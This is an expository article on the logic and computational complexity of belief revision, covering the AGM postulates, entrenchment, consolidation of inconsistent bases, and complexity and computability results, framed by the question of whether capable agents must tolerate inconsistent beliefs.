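# Must capable agents tolerate inconsistent beliefs, and what this means for goal stability

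## Inconsistent beliefs and the standard theory of belief revision

Belief revision is how an agent, such as a person, a database or an AI system, changes its beliefs when it learns something that conflicts with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces the formal study of this process to programmers, who have needed procedures for updating databases since the beginning of computing, and to philosophers, who asked how a rational thinker or a science should change its mind. Both groups mostly aimed for consistent beliefs, meaning beliefs that could all be true together.

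An agent that has many beliefs and keeps learning will eventually hold some that conflict, and removing every conflict may take more computing power than it has. This raises the question of whether a capable agent must tolerate some contradictions. The answer matters because agents act on their beliefs. An agent with contradictory beliefs might make choices that guarantee a loss, or its preferences might become incoherent. It might also fail to keep its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake, as it learns and modifies itself. Goal stability is the persistence of final goals through such changes.

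### Why one contradiction spreads

A set of sentences *entails* a sentence q when q is true in every possible situation in which all the sentences in the set are true. Write ¬p for "not p", p ∨ q for "p or q" (or both), and p ∧ q for "p and q". In classical logic, the logic of ordinary mathematics, a contradiction entails every sentence whatever. Logicians call this rule *explosion*, and the derivation takes four lines:

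1. p (the agent believes this)
2. ¬p (the agent believes this too)
3. p ∨ q (from line 1, since "p or anything" is true if p is)
4. q (from lines 2 and 3, since one of p and q holds and it is not p)

Because q can be any sentence, an agent can derive from "the shop is open" and "the shop is not open" that the moon is made of cheese, and by the same four lines that it is not. Both steps look harmless on their own, and people use them daily. Some logicians avoid the conclusion by giving up one of the steps, which yields a logic without explosion.

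Lines 1 and 2 are a *flat contradiction*, a sentence and its own negation. An agent can find one by scanning its list of beliefs for such pairs. The sentences "Ann is taller than Bo", "Bo is taller than Cy" and "Cy is taller than Ann" are *jointly inconsistent*, because any two can be true together but all three cannot. Scanning for a sentence and its negation will not reveal this. The agent has to combine sentences, and in a large stock of beliefs the inconsistent combination might involve dozens of them.

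An inconsistency is *undetected* while the agent has not noticed it. It is *tolerated* if the agent keeps it and goes on reasoning with the sentences involved, whether or not it has noticed. Suppose an accountant knows that two ledgers disagree and keeps working from both until the audit. She is tolerating a detected inconsistency. She would not be tolerating it if she stopped using either ledger until the audit, even though the two would still disagree. An agent can also tolerate an inconsistency without deciding to, if it reasons from a jointly inconsistent set but has never combined the sentences that would reveal the conflict.

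The word "must" is also ambiguous, because an agent might have to tolerate inconsistent beliefs for different reasons. It might lack the time or memory to find and remove every contradiction, in which case a faster agent could tolerate fewer. Or it might use evidence well and still end up with inconsistent beliefs, because the evidence strongly supports each of many sentences and also supports the claim that at least one of them is false. More computing power would not change that. Self-reference can also cause trouble, since an agent that reasons about its own beliefs can meet sentences whose truth depends on whether it accepts them. An argument for one kind of necessity does not establish the others. For example, showing that consistency requires too much computation does not show that an agent with unlimited computation would be wrong to be consistent.

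### Belief sets and belief bases

The standard theory of how to stay consistent is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who proposed it in 1985 in *On the logic of theory change*. It represents an agent's beliefs as a *belief set*, a set of sentences K that contains everything that follows logically from it. If Cn(A) is the set of all consequences of A, then K is a belief set exactly when K = Cn(K).

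This is a large idealisation. An agent that believes p also believes p ∨ q, p ∨ q ∨ r and so on without end, as well as every theorem of logic, which is called *logical omniscience*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Isaac Levi, whose work in the 1970s supplied much of the theory's framework, read belief sets more modestly. He took K to contain the sentences that the agent is *committed* to believing, not all of which it actually believes. On this reading, an agent with contradictory beliefs is committed to believing every sentence, though it is unlikely to have drawn most of those conclusions.

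*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that agents with limited resources cannot use AGM without modification, because a machine cannot store an infinite set. It can store a *belief base*, which is a finite list of sentences from which its other beliefs follow. Every base A determines a belief set Cn(A), but many different bases determine the same belief set, and which base an agent has can affect how its beliefs change when it learns something.

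The encyclopedia's example has two people, Abe and Bob. Let p be "the Liberal Party will support the steel subsidy" and q be "Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it". Abe's base contains p and q, and Bob's contains p and "p if and only if q". Their belief sets are identical until both learn that p is false. Abe replaces p with ¬p and keeps q, so he still expects Ms Smith to vote for the subsidy. Bob also replaces p with ¬p but keeps "p if and only if q", so he concludes that she will not. A belief set does not record which beliefs depend on which others, so in AGM that information must come from a separate preference about which beliefs to keep.

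By explosion, the only inconsistent belief set is the one containing every sentence of the language, but there are many inconsistent belief bases. For example, {p, ¬p, r} contains a contradiction about p, and {r, ¬r, p} contains one about r. An agent that stores either base can tell which sentence the contradiction is about.

### The eight postulates

AGM has three ways of changing a belief set. *Expansion*, written K + p, adds p together with whatever then follows: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). Nothing goes out, so the result may be inconsistent. *Contraction*, K ÷ p, gives up p and enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest. *Revision*, K ∗ p, accepts p while keeping the whole consistent. Expansion has an exact definition. For contraction and revision there are usually several acceptable results, so the theory lays down conditions that any rational operation should meet. These are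 the ones for revision:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent believes the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The agent ends up with nothing beyond what follows from its old beliefs and p together. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p does not conflict with the old beliefs, the agent just adds it and loses nothing. |
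| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | A new sentence that does not contradict itself leaves the agent consistent. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the news makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Learning p and q at once gives nothing beyond revising by p and then adding q. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q) | If q fits with the result of revising by p, learning both at once gives no less than revising by p and then adding q. |

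The fifth postulate, Consistency, rules out contradictions. It places a condition on p but none on K.

Success is the most controversial postulate on the list. It gives new information priority over everything the agent believed before. If the new information is itself a contradiction, Success requires the agent to add it to the belief set, which then contains every sentence. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, ask in what sense anyone could learn a contradiction, and doubt that an agent should always accept even consistent information. Their example is a scientist who thinks that heavy objects fall faster than light ones, and who drops a five-kilogram textbook and a very light novel from the tower of Pisa. The two land at the same moment, but the scientist will probably not abandon the theory after a single trial. One can save Success by saying that revision starts only once the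 agent has accepted the new information, but then the theory doesn't explain how the agent decides whether to accept it, which is much of the difficulty in a real conflict.

### Revision through maximal consistent subsets

The postulates describe what a good result looks like without a method for getting there. One method begins from the thought that an agent should keep as much as it can. To revise K by p:

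1. Find the subsets of K that are consistent with p and as large as possible, so that adding any further member of K would create a conflict with p.
2. Select the best of these subsets, by whatever standard the agent has.
3. Keep the sentences that belong to every selected subset.
4. Add p, and everything that then follows.

Steps 1 to 3 contract K by ¬p, since a set is consistent with p exactly when it does not entail ¬p. Step 4 expands the result by p. The procedure, called partial meet revision, therefore has the form K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, which is known as the Levi identity.

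Selecting several subsets and keeping only what they share avoids a problem that Doyle (1990) reports in *Rational Belief Revision*. If the agent believed ¬p and now learns p, keeping all of a single subset leaves it with an opinion on every question, even those unrelated to p. Because K is logically closed and contained ¬p, it also contained ¬p ∨ y and ¬p ∨ ¬y for every sentence y. A largest subset consistent with p always contains at least one of the two. Once p is added, the first implies y and the second implies ¬y, so the agent ends up believing y or believing ¬y.

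The opposite extreme, keeping only what all the largest subsets have in common, also fails. Let y be any old belief that p does not entail. K contained ¬y ∨ ¬p because it follows from ¬p, and some largest subset keeps that sentence. That subset cannot also contain y, because the two together entail ¬p, so the agent loses y. Once p is added, the agent believes only p and its consequences, Cn({p}).

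Useful revision lies between the extremes and depends on how the agent selects subsets. The main theorem of the 1985 theory is that an operation meets the first six postulates if and only if it comes from some selection in this way. It meets all eight if and only if the selection always picks the best subsets according to a transitive ranking, meaning that if one subset is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. The extremes are less harmful for belief bases, since a base need not contain the idle consequences that caused the problems. Doyle credits the computer scientist Bernhard Nebel with showing that on a finite base, picking a single largest subset is just as rational as the more elaborate procedure. A single subset is also much easier to compute with than the overlap of many.

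### Revision through entrenchment

Instead of ranking whole subsets, an agent can rank sentences by how unwilling it is to give them up. Gärdenfors called this ranking *epistemic entrenchment*. A physicist who sees an odd meter reading will doubt the reading before doubting the conservation of energy, so the law is more entrenched. Write p ≤ q for "q is at least as entrenched as p", and p < q for "q is more entrenched than p". The ranking has to meet five conditions:

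- It is transitive: if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
- If p entails q, then p ≤ q. The agent cannot give up q and keep p, so q can never be the easier one to lose.
- Either p ≤ p ∧ q or q ≤ p ∧ q. To stop believing "p and q" the agent has to stop believing at least one of them, so the conjunction is as secure as its weaker half.
- If K is consistent, the sentences at the very bottom are exactly those outside K.
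- Only logical truths are at the very top.

Revision is then simple to state. To accept p, the agent looks up how entrenched ¬p is, keeps every belief ranked strictly above it, and adds p:

K ∗ p = {q ∈ K : ¬p < q} + p

*Base Revision Operations and Schemes* calls this cut revision, because the agent cuts its ranked beliefs at a certain level. Cut revision satisfies all eight postulates, and every operation that satisfies all eight arises from some entrenchment ranking. So a ranking of sentences and a transitive ranking of subsets lead to the same class of revisions, although the intuitions behind them differ.

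An entrenchment ranking is hard to specify because, as Nebel notes, with n basic sentences it requires ordering 2ⁿ sentences, which is more than a billion when n is thirty. Nebel proposes ranking only the sentences in the base, by sorting them into a few priority classes. These classes determine the rest of the ranking. To find how entrenched a sentence is, the agent starts with the top class and adds lower classes in order until it can derive the sentence. The sentence is as entrenched as the last class added.

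### A worked example

Almeida and Casals adapt a small case from a textbook by Fermé and Hansson. An agent holds three sentences:

- j: John was born in Portugal.
- m: Pedro was born in Massaguassú.
- c: John and Pedro are compatriots.

From these it has inferred that Massaguassú is in Portugal. Now it learns n, that Massaguassú is in Brazil and is not itself a country. The second part of n rules out a case like Lesotho, which lies wholly inside South Africa, though being born there does not make someone South African. The sentences conflict only if we also assume that compatriots were born in the same country and that no town lies in two countries. With those assumptions held fixed, j, m, c and n cannot all be true, although any three of them can.

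Take the method of largest subsets first, applied to the base {j, m, c}. Three subsets are consistent with n and as large as possible:

| Kept | Given up | What the agent now concludes |
|---|---|---|
| j, m | c | Pedro was born in Brazil, and he and John are not compatriots. |
| j, c | m | Both were born in Portugal, and Pedro comes from some other town. |
| m, c | j | Both were born in Brazil. |

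All three options would make the agent consistent, and logic does not favour any of them. If the agent selects only {j, m}, it ends with j, m and n. If it cannot decide between {j, m} and {m, c}, it keeps what they share and ends with m and n. If it cannot choose among all three options, it keeps none of the original three beliefs.

Suppose the agent has seen both birth certificates but only overheard c as a remark at a party. It puts j and m in a high priority class and c in a low one. The high class alone does not entail ¬n, but adding c does, so ¬n is exactly as entrenched as c. The agent keeps only the beliefs that are strictly more entrenched than that, namely j and m with their consequences, and adds n. It now believes that John and Pedro are not compatriots, which agrees with the first row of the table.

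Cut revision can discard beliefs unrelated to the contradiction. Suppose the agent also heard at the party that Pedro plays chess, and gives this belief the same low priority as c. Cut revision removes the whole low-priority class, so the agent loses the belief about chess too, although it has nothing to do with where anyone was born. The method of largest subsets would have kept it in every row. Nebel admits that the cut is radical and could be seen as violating the principle of minimal change. Yet cut revision satisfies all eight postulates, which guarantee a consistent result but allow a good deal of needless loss.

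### Starting from an inconsistent belief set

In the cases so far, the agent's beliefs were consistent before the news arrived. Suppose instead that it added n to its belief set and removed nothing. Its belief set would then contain every sentence in the language, including "Pedro is Brazilian" and "Pedro is not Brazilian", and "the flight leaves at nine" and "the flight does not leave at nine". If the agent chooses by predicting what each action would lead to, its belief set contains both "a good outcome" and "a bad outcome" for every action, so nothing in it favours one choice over another.

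AGM nevertheless provides a way out. The Consistency postulate holds for every K, so an agent with this belief set that revises by any consistent sentence p must go from believing everything to having consistent beliefs in one step. But the postulates that normally tie the new beliefs to the old ones no longer constrain the result. Inclusion limits K ∗ p to what is in K + p, which is now the whole language, and Vacuity applies only when ¬p is missing from K, which contains every sentence. The remaining postulates require the result to contain p, be closed and consistent, and fit with what the agent would have concluded from related news. None of these requirements depends on what the agent believed before it fell into contradiction. Revision in AGM is a function of the belief set and the news, and there is only one inconsistent belief set. So a botanist and a banker who have each contradicted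 themselves would end up with identical beliefs if they used the same revision function and received the same news.

Freund and Lehmann made this exit a general policy in 1994. Under their extra postulate, as Friedman and Halpern describe it, whenever new information conflicts with an agent's beliefs, the agent revises as though it had held the inconsistent belief set, and so starts from scratch. Freund and Lehmann conceded that the policy is severe. Someone who takes a strange animal for a bird, sees that it is red, and then hears from an expert that it is a mammal would no longer believe that it is red.

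Friedman and Halpern think that the escape should not exist. Their argument depends on the model of belief in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, which gives an agent a *plausibility measure*, a generalisation of probability that assigns each set of possible situations a value on an ordered scale. The lowest value means "completely implausible". The agent believes a sentence when the sentence is more plausible than its negation. It learns by conditioning, which means that it discards the situations an observation rules out and keeps the order of the rest. In this model an agent has inconsistent beliefs only if *every* situation it considers has the lowest value. Conditioning cannot raise a situation above the lowest value, so such an agent stays inconsistent whatever it observes afterwards.

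Their model therefore reproduces every AGM revision that starts from a consistent belief set, but none that starts from the inconsistent set. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, they decline to alter the model and instead call the requirement that an agent escape inconsistency a defect in the AGM postulates. To escape, the agent would need an ordering that makes some situations more plausible than others, but to be in the inconsistent state it must find all of them completely implausible. Friedman and Halpern remark that these two requirements "seem somewhat inconsistent".

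A defender of AGM can answer that the ordering need not be part of the agent's beliefs. It might belong to the revision operation, which the agent still has when its beliefs have collapsed. This reply is coherent, but the defender must then accept that the agent recovers by using something other than its beliefs. The objection is also narrow, since Friedman and Halpern do not deny that an agent can cope with contradictory reports, such as p on Monday, ¬p on Tuesday and p again on Wednesday. The agent can change its mind each time without ever having an inconsistent belief set. Their argument also does not apply to an agent whose state is richer than a belief set or a plausibility ordering.

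An agent with a belief base is in that position. If its base is {j, m, c, n}, the four sentences are still distinct, and the agent can repair the base by dropping one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this *consolidation*, which means removing enough of the more dispensable sentences to restore consistency. There are now four largest consistent subsets instead of three, because n no longer has priority over the other sentences, so the agent may decide that the news about Massaguassú was wrong. Consolidation has no plausible counterpart for belief sets, because an inconsistent belief set has lost every distinction that could guide the repair.

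Bases also permit a form of revision that deliberately passes through a contradiction. In *external revision*, the agent first adds p to its base and only then removes what supports ¬p, so in between it believes both. In *internal revision*, it does the removal first, so in between it believes neither. The intermediate state has no duration in the formalism, but in a working system it could last for a second or a year, and an agent that has not finished, or not started, its repairs is still in it. Such an agent can tell its beliefs apart, which an agent with an inconsistent belief set could not do. But it cannot yet reason from them safely, because every sentence still follows from its base if it applies classical logic without restriction. The base makes repair possible, but the agent needs some other mechanism to keep its reasoning safe until the repair is done.

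### The complexity classes

How long an agent might have to wait depends on how hard the repair is, and complexity theory measures this by how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial* time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. NP contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof is hard. One example is whether a finite list of sentences built from "and", "or" and "not" is consistent. The proof is an assignment of true and false to the basic sentences that makes the whole list true. In coNP, every "no" answer has such a proof. Whether a list entails q is a coNP problem, since an assignment that makes the list true and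 q false proves that it does not. The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains problems with one such search nested inside another, of the form "is there an x such that for every y ...?" or "for every x, is there a y such that ...?". A problem is *hard* for a class if a computer can translate every problem in the class into it in polynomial time, and *complete* for the class if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe that the hard problems for NP, coNP and the second level have no polynomial-time solution, though nobody has proved it. A problem is *intractable* if, on that belief, the time it needs in the worst case grows faster than any polynomial. Almeida and Casals note that exact AGM revision is intractable in this sense.

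## How much computation it takes to keep beliefs consistent

Almeida and Casals describe how exact complexity results replaced Doyle's informal observations about whether belief revision is feasible. These results cover checking whether beliefs conflict, repairing them once, repairing them repeatedly, and doing the same with degrees of belief.

### Checking for a contradiction

Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a finite list of sentences built with "and", "or" and "not" is consistent. No known method can decide this in polynomial time for every list.

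The most direct way to check whether beliefs are consistent is a truth table, which has one row for each way of making the basic sentences true or false. Every additional basic sentence doubles the number of rows. In the 1980s the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton. He calculated that in twenty billion years, a common estimate at the time for the age of the universe, it could not finish the table for 138 logically independent propositions.

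The arithmetic is right. If a proton is 10⁻¹⁵ metres across, light crosses it in about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. Twenty billion years is about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the computer can check about 1.9 × 10⁴¹ rows. That is enough for the 1.7 × 10⁴¹ rows in a table for 137 propositions, but not for the 3.5 × 10⁴¹ rows needed for 138. With current figures for the size of the proton and the age of the universe, the computer would fail at 136.

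The calculation measures the truth table, though, and there are better methods. Programs called SAT solvers build an assignment piece by piece, and when a partial assignment already makes some sentence false, they skip every row that extends it. They often handle lists with many thousands of basic sentences. NP-completeness is a claim about the worst case, and some lists defeat every known solver. (The 138 propositions also have to be the ingredients of the agent's beliefs. If the beliefs themselves were logically independent, they could not conflict.)

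First-order logic adds "every" and "some". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that checking consistency in this logic is undecidable, so no program gives the right answer for every list of beliefs. A program can go through all possible proofs one after another, and if the list is inconsistent, it will eventually reach a proof of a contradiction. If the list is consistent, the program may run forever, and the agent cannot in general tell whether it will find a contradiction later.

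### How the possible repairs multiply

An agent that finds a conflict among its beliefs must decide which to give up, and it may have many options. Nebel gives an example with a belief base of 2m sentences, p₁ to pₘ and q₁ to qₘ. Suppose there are m employees, where pᵢ means "employee i works on Monday" and qᵢ means "employee i works on Tuesday". The agent then learns that each employee works on exactly one of the two days, so each pᵢ is equivalent to ¬qᵢ.

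To keep as much as possible, the agent must give up one sentence about each employee and keep the other. With two employees there are four largest subsets consistent with the news:

| Kept | Given up |
|---|---|
| p₁, p₂ | q₁, q₂ |
| p₁, q₂ | q₁, p₂ |
| q₁, p₂ | p₁, q₂ |
| q₁, q₂ | p₁, p₂ |

Each additional employee doubles the number of subsets, so m employees give 2ᵐ. With thirty employees, the agent has 1,073,741,824 ways to repair a base of only sixty sentences.

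If the agent has no reason to prefer some of these subsets, it can believe whatever follows from each of them combined with the news. The obvious way to store the result is as one long sentence, "this subset or that subset or ...", with over a billion parts. In this example the agent can store just the news, because the subsets match exactly the possibilities that the news allows, so it ends up believing only the news and its consequences. But Nebel cites a result by Cadoli, Donini and Schaerf that revised bases have no compact form in general, unless the polynomial hierarchy *collapses*. A collapse would mean that from some level upwards, nesting further searches makes problems no harder. Most researchers doubt that the hierarchy collapses.

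Another option is to keep only the stored sentences that appear in all the largest subsets. This policy is called "when in doubt, throw it out". The result is always short, because it contains only sentences from the old base plus the new information, but the agent loses more conclusions. Suppose it had learned only that nobody works on both days. "Employee 1 works on Monday or Tuesday" follows from each of the largest subsets, but no stored sentence about employee 1 is in all of them, so the policy discards that conclusion too.

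### Inference after a repair

Complexity theorists usually study revision by asking whether an agent with a given base believes a sentence s after revising it in light of some news. When the agent treats all the largest subsets alike, the answer is yes if s follows from each of them together with the news. To show that the answer is no, one can guess a subset and check that it is consistent with the news, that no discarded sentence could be restored without contradiction, and that s does not follow. These checks are themselves consistency problems, so the search for a subset contains further searches.

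Nebel (1992) proved in *Syntax-Based Approaches to Belief Revision* that the question is complete for Π₂ᵖ, the class at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy made up of problems of the form "for every x, is there a y such that ...?". According to *A general approach to belief change in answer set programming* (2009), which extends the result to revising a type of logic program, Eiter and Gottlob (1992) showed the same for several approaches to propositional revision in *On the Complexity of Propositional Knowledge Base Revision, Updates, and Counterfactuals*. Nebel also credits Eiter and Gottlob with showing that the "when in doubt, throw it out" policy is hard for Π₂ᵖ, so the shorter revised base it produces is no easier to find.

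The hardness proof uses an agent that receives no new information and only has to consolidate a base that is already inconsistent. F is a formula that contains two groups of basic sentences, the p's and the r's, and the agent's base consists of every p, the negation of every p, and ¬F. Each largest consistent subset settles every p as true or false. It also contains ¬F, unless that choice makes F true whatever the r's are. So after consolidation the agent still believes ¬F exactly when no way of settling the p's guarantees F.

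If F is p ∨ r, the base is {p, ¬p, ¬(p ∨ r)} and its largest consistent subsets are {p} and {¬p, ¬(p ∨ r)}. The agent loses ¬F, because making p true guarantees F. If F is p ∧ r, both largest consistent subsets contain ¬(p ∧ r), so the agent keeps it, because no truth value for p alone guarantees F. With a hundred p's and a hundred r's, the agent would have to search through assignments of truth values to the p's and, for each one, search through assignments to the r's. An agent could instead leave the base inconsistent and use a logic without explosion, though inference in such a logic also takes computation.

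Although this problem is on the second level, in the worst case it probably takes about as long in practice as ordinary consistency checking. Exhaustive search solves both in exponential time, and probably nothing does fundamentally better on either, which is why Nebel calls the practical meaning of the result "somewhat unsatisfying". The two problems differ more when the agent restricts its language to make consistency checks fast. Ordinary inference then becomes fast too, but the agent still has to deal with all the largest subsets.

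### Schemes that need fewer consistency checks

In full propositional logic, even an agent with no previous beliefs faces a coNP-complete problem when it has to decide whether s follows from the new information. Schemes differ in how many such problems the agent must solve, and this depends largely on how much of what it believed it is willing to give up.

At one extreme, the agent checks once whether the news conflicts with its base. If it doesn't, the agent adds the news, and if it does, the agent discards the entire base and keeps only the news. A second check determines whether s follows, so an agent with a SAT solver needs two calls to stay consistent and answer a question. Measured in solver calls, consistency alone takes fairly little computation, and most of the added computation comes from trying to preserve as many old beliefs as possible.

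Nebel's two cheaper schemes lie in between. Both sort the base into priority classes. An example from *Syntax-Based Approaches to Belief Revision*, with two beliefs added here, shows how they differ. An investigator has these beliefs about a suspect, from the highest priority to the lowest:

1. Anyone who goes swimming at the beach while the sun is shining gets a tan.
2. The sun was shining.
3. The suspect went swimming at the beach, and the suspect owns a dog. (These are two separate sentences, both from the suspect's own statement.)
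4. The suspect has changed jobs. (This is gossip from a neighbour.)

The investigator then sees that the suspect has no tan. Classes 1 and 2 are consistent with this observation, but adding the beach story creates a conflict. *Cut revision*, which the previous section introduced, keeps the classes above the conflict and discards the rest. *Linear revision* goes through the classes from the top, keeps each class that is consistent with the observation and everything kept so far, and skips the others. *Prioritised base revision* also starts from the top, but keeps as much of each class as it can.

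| Scheme | Beliefs it discards | Computation for n classes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut revision | The beach story, the dog and the new job | About log n calls to an NP solver |
| Linear revision | The beach story and the dog | About n calls to an NP solver |
| Prioritised base revision | The beach story | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

On all three schemes the investigator concludes that the suspect lied about the beach. Cut revision needs few tests because the agent can find the cut by repeated halving. It tests whether the top half of the classes conflicts with the new information, then moves up or down by a quarter, then by an eighth. With a thousand classes it needs about ten tests, plus one to answer a question, whereas linear revision needs about a thousand. Each test is still an NP-complete problem. Nebel proves only an upper bound for cut revision, but revision is both NP-hard and coNP-hard, so the bound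 can't be lowered much. He proves that linear revision is complete for the class of problems that can be solved with about n calls to an NP oracle.

Both schemes satisfy all eight AGM postulates, and each can do anything the other can, given a suitable base. But the most natural translation from linear to cut revision turns n classes into 2ⁿ − 1, so ten classes become 1,023. Cut revision takes less computation but may need a far larger base to express the same preferences about what to keep.

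In Nebel's analysis, the schemes that satisfy more of the postulates need less computation. Those that satisfy all eight need only polynomially many calls to an NP solver. One of these, by Mukesh Dalal, picks the situations that differ from the old beliefs on the fewest basic sentences. Base revision without priorities fails the last postulate, Subexpansion, and is Π₂ᵖ-complete. This is a pattern among the schemes Nebel examined and not a theorem about all revision, but it suggests that revision takes more computation when a scheme does not choose between many equally good repairs.

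### Horn clauses

An agent can also save computation by restricting what it can express. A *Horn clause* is a rule such as "if a and b, then c", a plain fact such as "a", or a prohibition such as "not both a and b". To check whether a set of Horn clauses is consistent, the agent starts from the facts, applies the rules until nothing new follows, and looks for a violated prohibition. This takes polynomial time. Adaricheva, Sloan and colleagues, in *Horn Belief Contraction*, give this advantage over full propositional logic as the reason for studying belief change in Horn logic. However, no set of Horn clauses can express "the butler or the cook did it" without settling which one.

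The investigator's beliefs about the suspect and the news that there is no tan can all be written as Horn clauses, which lets cut and linear revision run in polynomial time. Horn clauses do not guarantee this for every scheme. In the employee example, "nobody works on both Monday and Tuesday" is a set of Horn clauses, but the base still has 2ᵐ largest consistent subsets. Nebel found it unclear whether Horn clauses would help with Dalal's scheme.

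Nebel concludes that a feasible system needs a fast way to check consistency and a fast way to choose between repairs. It can check consistency quickly by restricting the language or by using a checker that misses some conflicts. An agent that uses an incomplete checker may be left with undetected contradictions.

### Revising again and again

An agent that keeps learning has to revise its beliefs repeatedly. Eiter and Gottlob (1993) studied this in *The Complexity of Nested Counterfactuals and Iterated Knowledge Base Revisions*, using conditionals such as "if the dam had burst, then if the siren had failed, people would have drowned". To evaluate one, the agent revises its beliefs by the first condition, revises the result by the second, and checks the conclusion. They showed that this is Π₂ᵖ-complete, so a chain of revisions is in the same complexity class as a single one. If the statement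 can also negate the inner conditionals, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and includes all levels of the polynomial hierarchy. A conditional inside the premise is most likely much harder to evaluate than one inside the conclusion.

Most theories of repeated revision change an ordering of possible situations by plausibility, rather than a list of sentences. The agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible situations. *Lexicographic revision* by p makes every situation where p is true more plausible than every situation where it is false. *Natural revision* moves only the most plausible situations where p is true to the top.

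Liberatore (2021), in *On Mixed Iterated Revisions*, argues that an agent needs both natural and lexicographic revision. In one example, a friend tells a hunter that there is a strange bird in a thicket, and the village postman says that he saw something red there. The hunter throws stones into the thicket, nothing happens, and it turns out that the two were joking and there is no bird. The hunter should then stop believing that there is a bird or anything red in the thicket. Natural revision by "bird", "red" and "not a bird" gives this result, while lexicographic revision leaves the hunter believing that something red is there. But if the hunter had seen a red animal up close and it had turned out not to be a bird, lexicographic revision would be right to keep "red". The sentences are the same in both cases, so the agent has to choose its method based on how it got the information.

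With n basic sentences, there are 2ⁿ situations to order by plausibility, too many to write down. The agent can store a list of its revisions and work out the ordering when needed. Liberatore shows that inference from lists that mix most of the common kinds of revision needs only polynomially many calls to a SAT solver. This inference problem is complete for Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems solvable in that way. One kind, *very radical revision*, which treats all situations that contradict the new information as equally implausible, needs only about log n calls. So a long history of these revisions can be easier to reason from than a single repair that considers all the largest consistent subsets of the beliefs.

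The list of revisions keeps growing, however, while the agent's memory is limited. Liberatore (2024), in *Can we forget how we learned?*, asks when an agent can delete its oldest revision without losing information. If the agent began with no opinions and has made two lexicographic revisions, the older one is redundant exactly when its sentence is a contradiction, a logical truth, or equivalent to the newer sentence or its negation. Checking this is coNP-complete, but takes polynomial time if both sentences are Horn. For lists that mix different kinds of revision, Liberatore (2025), in *Forgetting in short and heterogeneous sequences of belief revisions*, shows that the check is at least as hard as deciding, for two given sentences, whether one is consistent and the other inconsistent. Choosing what to forget without losing information may therefore be intractable.

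### Contractions that no program can compute

With finitely many basic sentences, only finitely many sentences differ in meaning, so an agent with enough time could check every case. Klumpp and Ribeiro (2024), in *Effective AGM Belief Contraction*, examine logics where infinitely many sentences differ in meaning, including the temporal logics engineers use to specify how software should behave. They ask whether a program can carry out AGM contraction in these logics, however long it takes.

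Their argument works by counting:

1. If a belief set contains infinitely many non-equivalent sentences, it contains an infinite family in which no two sentences can both be false. In arithmetic, an example is "x is not 0", "x is not 1", "x is not 2" and so on.
2. Take any AGM contraction and put the family in some order. To give up a sentence s, find the first member f of the family for which "s or f" is not a logical truth, and contract by "s or f". This also removes s, because s entails "s or f".
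3. The new operation is again an AGM contraction, and different orders of the family give different contractions.
4. An infinite family has uncountably many orders, but there are only countably many programs. So no program computes most of these contractions.

A similar counting argument shows that no system of finite descriptions covers all the belief sets of such a logic. An agent can avoid uncomputable contractions by limiting itself to belief sets with finitely many non-equivalent sentences, but it then loses most of the benefit of the richer logic.

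The theorem does not depend on any conjecture about P and NP, but it is less damaging than it may sound, because an agent needs only one computable contraction that suits it. Most functions from whole numbers to whole numbers are uncomputable for the same reason, but useful ones such as addition are still computable.

Klumpp and Ribeiro construct a large class of these for linear temporal logic, which describes an infinite sequence of time steps with expressions such as "at the next step" and "until". They represent the agent's beliefs by a *Büchi automaton*, a finite machine that reads an infinite timeline and accepts it if the machine passes through marked states infinitely often. The agent believes whatever is true in every accepted timeline. To give up a belief, the agent selects some timelines in which the belief is false, represents them by a second automaton, and merges it with the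 first.

In one example, an agent believes that Mauricio will swim infinitely often and wants to give up this belief. It finds timelines more plausible the sooner Mauricio swims, so it adds the timelines in which he swims today but only finitely often to those it considers possible. It then no longer believes that he will swim infinitely often, but still believes that he will swim at some point. Another automaton represents the plausibility ranking by reading two timelines side by side. A program can carry out the whole procedure.

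Whenever the agent gives up a sentence that is not a logical truth, its ranking must have most plausible timelines among those where the sentence is false. Suppose the agent instead ranked timelines as more plausible the *later* Mauricio first swims. It could not give up "Mauricio never swims", because for every timeline in which he swims there is a more plausible one in which he starts later. *Constructive Preference Relations* (Gaißer, Klumpp and Ribeiro, 2026) proves that no program can decide for every such automaton whether its ranking meets this condition. The paper also gives ways to construct rankings that are certain to meet it. An agent can therefore use a ranking constructed in one of these ways, but it has no general test for rankings it acquires in other ways.

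Sauerwald and Beierle (2022) prove in *Iterated Belief Change, Computationally* that for every computable function, some AGM revision operator computes it through repeated revision. The operator also satisfies the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, the standard conditions on repeated revision. One of them requires that if later news entails earlier news, having learned the earlier news makes no difference to what the agent now believes.

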